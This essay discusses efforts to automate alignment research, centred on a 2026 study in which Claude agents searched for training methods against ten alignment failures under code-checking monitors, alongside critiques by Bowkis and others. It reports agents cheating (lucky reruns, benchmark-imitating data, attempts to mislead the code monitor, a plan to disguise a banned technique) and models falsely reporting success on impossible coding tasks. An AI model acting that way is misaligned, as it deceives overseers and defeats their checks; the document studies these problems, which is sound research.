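Anthropic's announcement suggests that agents can make up for a lack of taste by trying far more ideas. Wen and colleagues write that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". Leike suggests letting models try many things that a person with good taste would skip, filtering the findings, and having models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

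This approach should work when each attempt is quick and the score is trustworthy. Trying hundreds of bad ideas is impractical if each experiment takes months. If the score has a flaw, more attempts make it more likely that the winning method exploits it. Running many attempts can therefore replace some of the taste needed to choose methods, but it increases the need for good judgement in designing the score.

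After the April experiment, Clark wrote that the true question was when machines could effectively propose their own research directions. Chen and colleagues tested a limited version of this in August, and their agents did as well with their own directions as with ideas from experienced researchers. But people had already chosen the problems and benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the agents could choose goals worth pursuing.

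The August evidence for diversity is weaker than the evidence for volume. When Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks, the team began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular families of methods. Teams that shared one human idea began with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later in the run all the teams had fallen to about 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. The experiment shows that different starting ideas did not help, but it did not test the effect of lasting diversity.

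In two other runs, a language model rejected any proposal it rated as not surprising enough. The agents' scores matched or beat those from the ordinary runs. In separate tests of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Forcing agents away from obvious ideas can clearly help, but two runs are too few to tell how often.

### The August 2026 study

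Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers had already built scores for. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, in open models with two to seven billion parameters.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
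| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
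| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

#### A score that is harder to exploit

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

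This resembles PGR, but 1 means perfect behaviour on the benchmark, whereas a PGR of 1 only means matching another trained model. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is low if a method makes little progress on even one benchmark. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 34%, but the geometric mean is only 17%. If it makes no progress on one of them, its total score is zero.

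Using several benchmarks was essential. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a single benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the other benchmarks. Some methods also raised the score by making the model refuse harmless requests.

An agent could also make a model safer by making it less capable, so Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school maths and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's.

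#### Checks before and after training

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then did the research, working in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each idea, a research agent wrote a short paper explaining the method and its motivation, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. One monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the paper accurately described the code.

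The agent could train the model only after that, for about 30 minutes on one processor. It submitted the trained model rather than a list of predictions, and a separate program ran the benchmarks. This prevents an agent from discovering the correct labels by changing one answer at a time, as some agents did in April.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark from the agents. It tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a new setting. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection, for example, had the model use software tools. Some hidden benchmarks were closer to the visible ones. The one for power seeking consisted of different games from the same collection.

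Finally, they tested the selected methods with Petri, an automated auditing tool. An auditing model invents a scenario, talks to the trained model for up to five turns and tries to provoke the misbehaviour. A judge rates the trained model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

#### What the agents achieved

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods still worked when Chen and colleagues used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the audits, the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison.

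Higher benchmark scores did not always bring safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for reducing deception, taken from different points on the leaderboard. The untrained model was rated 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced the rating to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. The difference between the two methods was well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement. The later part of the search may therefore have raised the scores without making the models much safer, although four methods for each of two failures are not enough to settle this.

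The check on general abilities was also fairly weak. The measured ability to follow instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them, although Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The tests were so small that a method usually failed only if the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities stayed the same.

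A larger experiment shows how much such checks can matter. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. This time, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.6, while the highest-scoring rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the check on refusals. The researchers could add this check in advance because they had foreseen the loophole.

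#### The human ideas

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to design a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the models. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

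The researchers could not run their ideas, see a score or fix a mistake, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the two results as directly comparable. The comparison supports the claim that a search with feedback beats a single untested proposal more strongly than it supports the claim that the agents are better researchers.

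One of Anthropic's graphs makes the agents' lead look larger than it was because it shows the human researchers' average result. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, and the six humans closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed roughly 60–70% of the gap. The two methods shared the central idea of training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

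#### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods

After each run, Claude models read the agents' full records, including their reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most were reruns done in the hope of a lucky score, but ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some cases fit more than one category. One agent planned to defend a banned technique as "a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough.

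None of the 39 cheating attempts became a reported method. The true number may be higher, because the monitors could find only cheating they recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

#### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In the longer term, Anthropic plans for each generation of models to help align the next. To test this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

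It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This result is much more encouraging than April's failed test on Claude Sonnet 4, but the two tests were different. In April the researchers moved a method from small models to a large one, while in August the agent searched on the large model itself. The 65% is also the best of many scores on the audit that the agent was optimising for, and Chen and colleagues report no hidden benchmark for this test. Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This comparison favours the agent, because production training has to address far more than ten failures.

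#### What the August design fixed

| Weakness in April | Change in August | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| One testbed determined the score | Several benchmarks, all of which must improve | The benchmarks are still stand-ins for behaviour in real use |
| Agents saw scores on the whole chat test | Hidden benchmarks and separate audits | The reported benchmark scores are still the highest of many |
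| Agents could work out hidden labels | Agents submit models, not predictions | Agents can still rerun a method and hope for luck |
| Researchers had not foreseen the hacks | Monitors check code in advance and records afterwards | The monitors and the agents are Claude models and may share blind spots |
| A method failed on a much larger model | Methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large | Those models were still far smaller than leading commercial ones |
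| Two people only tuned existing methods | 28 people designed their own methods | They could not test or revise them |

Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of their scaffold mattered. Besides the drop of about six percentage points without the shared forum, they found that giving a literature survey to agents without internet access raised the score for sycophancy by almost nine. But they ran each version only once for this comparison, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than either change.

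### Errors that reviewers would miss

Bowkis and colleagues published their objection in May, between the two Anthropic studies. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. They argue that the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong even if they are not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal).

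An assessment could fail because individual studies contain unnoticed errors. It could also fail when every study is sound but their uncertainties are *correlated*, meaning that the studies tend to be wrong together. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being false, which would invalidate every study. That chance is then at least 10%.

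Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with agents. Copies of one model share the same training and so may make the same mistakes. Training that rewards agents for human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers would have to find such errors in much more work, some of which might rest on arguments no person can follow.

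They challenge the premise in Anthropic's argument about fuzzier work. They accept that agents can optimise alignment metrics, and cite the April experiment as an example, but doubt that developers yet know how to train agents to judge hard-to-supervise work reliably. Weak-to-strong training relies on a model generalising beyond the labels it receives. If people cannot tell a good safety assessment from a bad one, they also cannot measure whether a model has learned to do so.

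Other forms of scalable oversight divide a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check. In a *debate*, for instance, two models argue about a claim until their disagreement narrows to a point that a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller judgements will still be fuzzy, and that existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine answers whose uncertainties are correlated.

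Researchers in most sciences can correct such mistakes by testing ideas against reality. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026) explains why this is harder in alignment. A company that wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with a virtual account and then a real one, which limits the risks and shows directly whether the system works. But nobody can safely test an alignment method by releasing a superintelligence that might be misaligned. If agents get useful feedback on making AI more capable but not on making it safe, alignment research could fall behind even if its problems are solvable.

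There is good evidence that current models make misleading claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many are relatively easy to catch today. They give good reasons to expect errors that reviewers would miss, but they don't estimate how common those errors would be.

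### Starting with measurable failures

Chen and colleagues respond that measurable failures are a comparatively safe place to start. In the first version of their study, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. They later changed this to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers. They also made the title more modest, changing "Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" to "Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures".

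This is a good reason to begin with such problems, but the objection about harder ones still stands. An agent that reduces deception on several benchmarks has done useful work, and a hidden test can reveal some of its mistakes. Someone must still judge whether those benchmarks represent deception in real use, and whether fixing ten known failures makes a model safe. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark. Some may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment far slower.

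Success on measurable problems may also make agents look more capable than they are on other kinds of work. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) argues that benchmarks contain too many tasks suited to hill-climbing. Models are especially good at these tasks, probably because the tasks also make good training material. Models seem to do worse on work that people grade by hand, though the paper's evidence for this is anecdotal.

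Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. Much alignment research consists of experiments, and Carlsmith is optimistic about checking it because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Conceptual research is harder to check because people can often evaluate it only by thinking about it. He expects automated experimental work to help a great deal with automating the rest. Leike, who is even more optimistic, argues that developers only need a trustworthy model that matches them at alignment research, and that they will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field.

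Bowkis and colleagues would reply that experts can understand a piece of research and still misjudge it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory showed otherwise.

They also propose experiments to test the disputed premise. Researchers could give agents tasks that an expert can grade but a non-expert cannot, and see whether an oversight method helps the non-expert judge the results. This resembles the sandwiching design Bowman and colleagues used in 2022. Researchers could also give agents the notes and code from a real project that finished after the agents' training cutoff, then compare the agents' conclusions with what the project found. In both cases the correct answer exists but is hidden from the people and agents under test, so researchers could count the errors that got past review.
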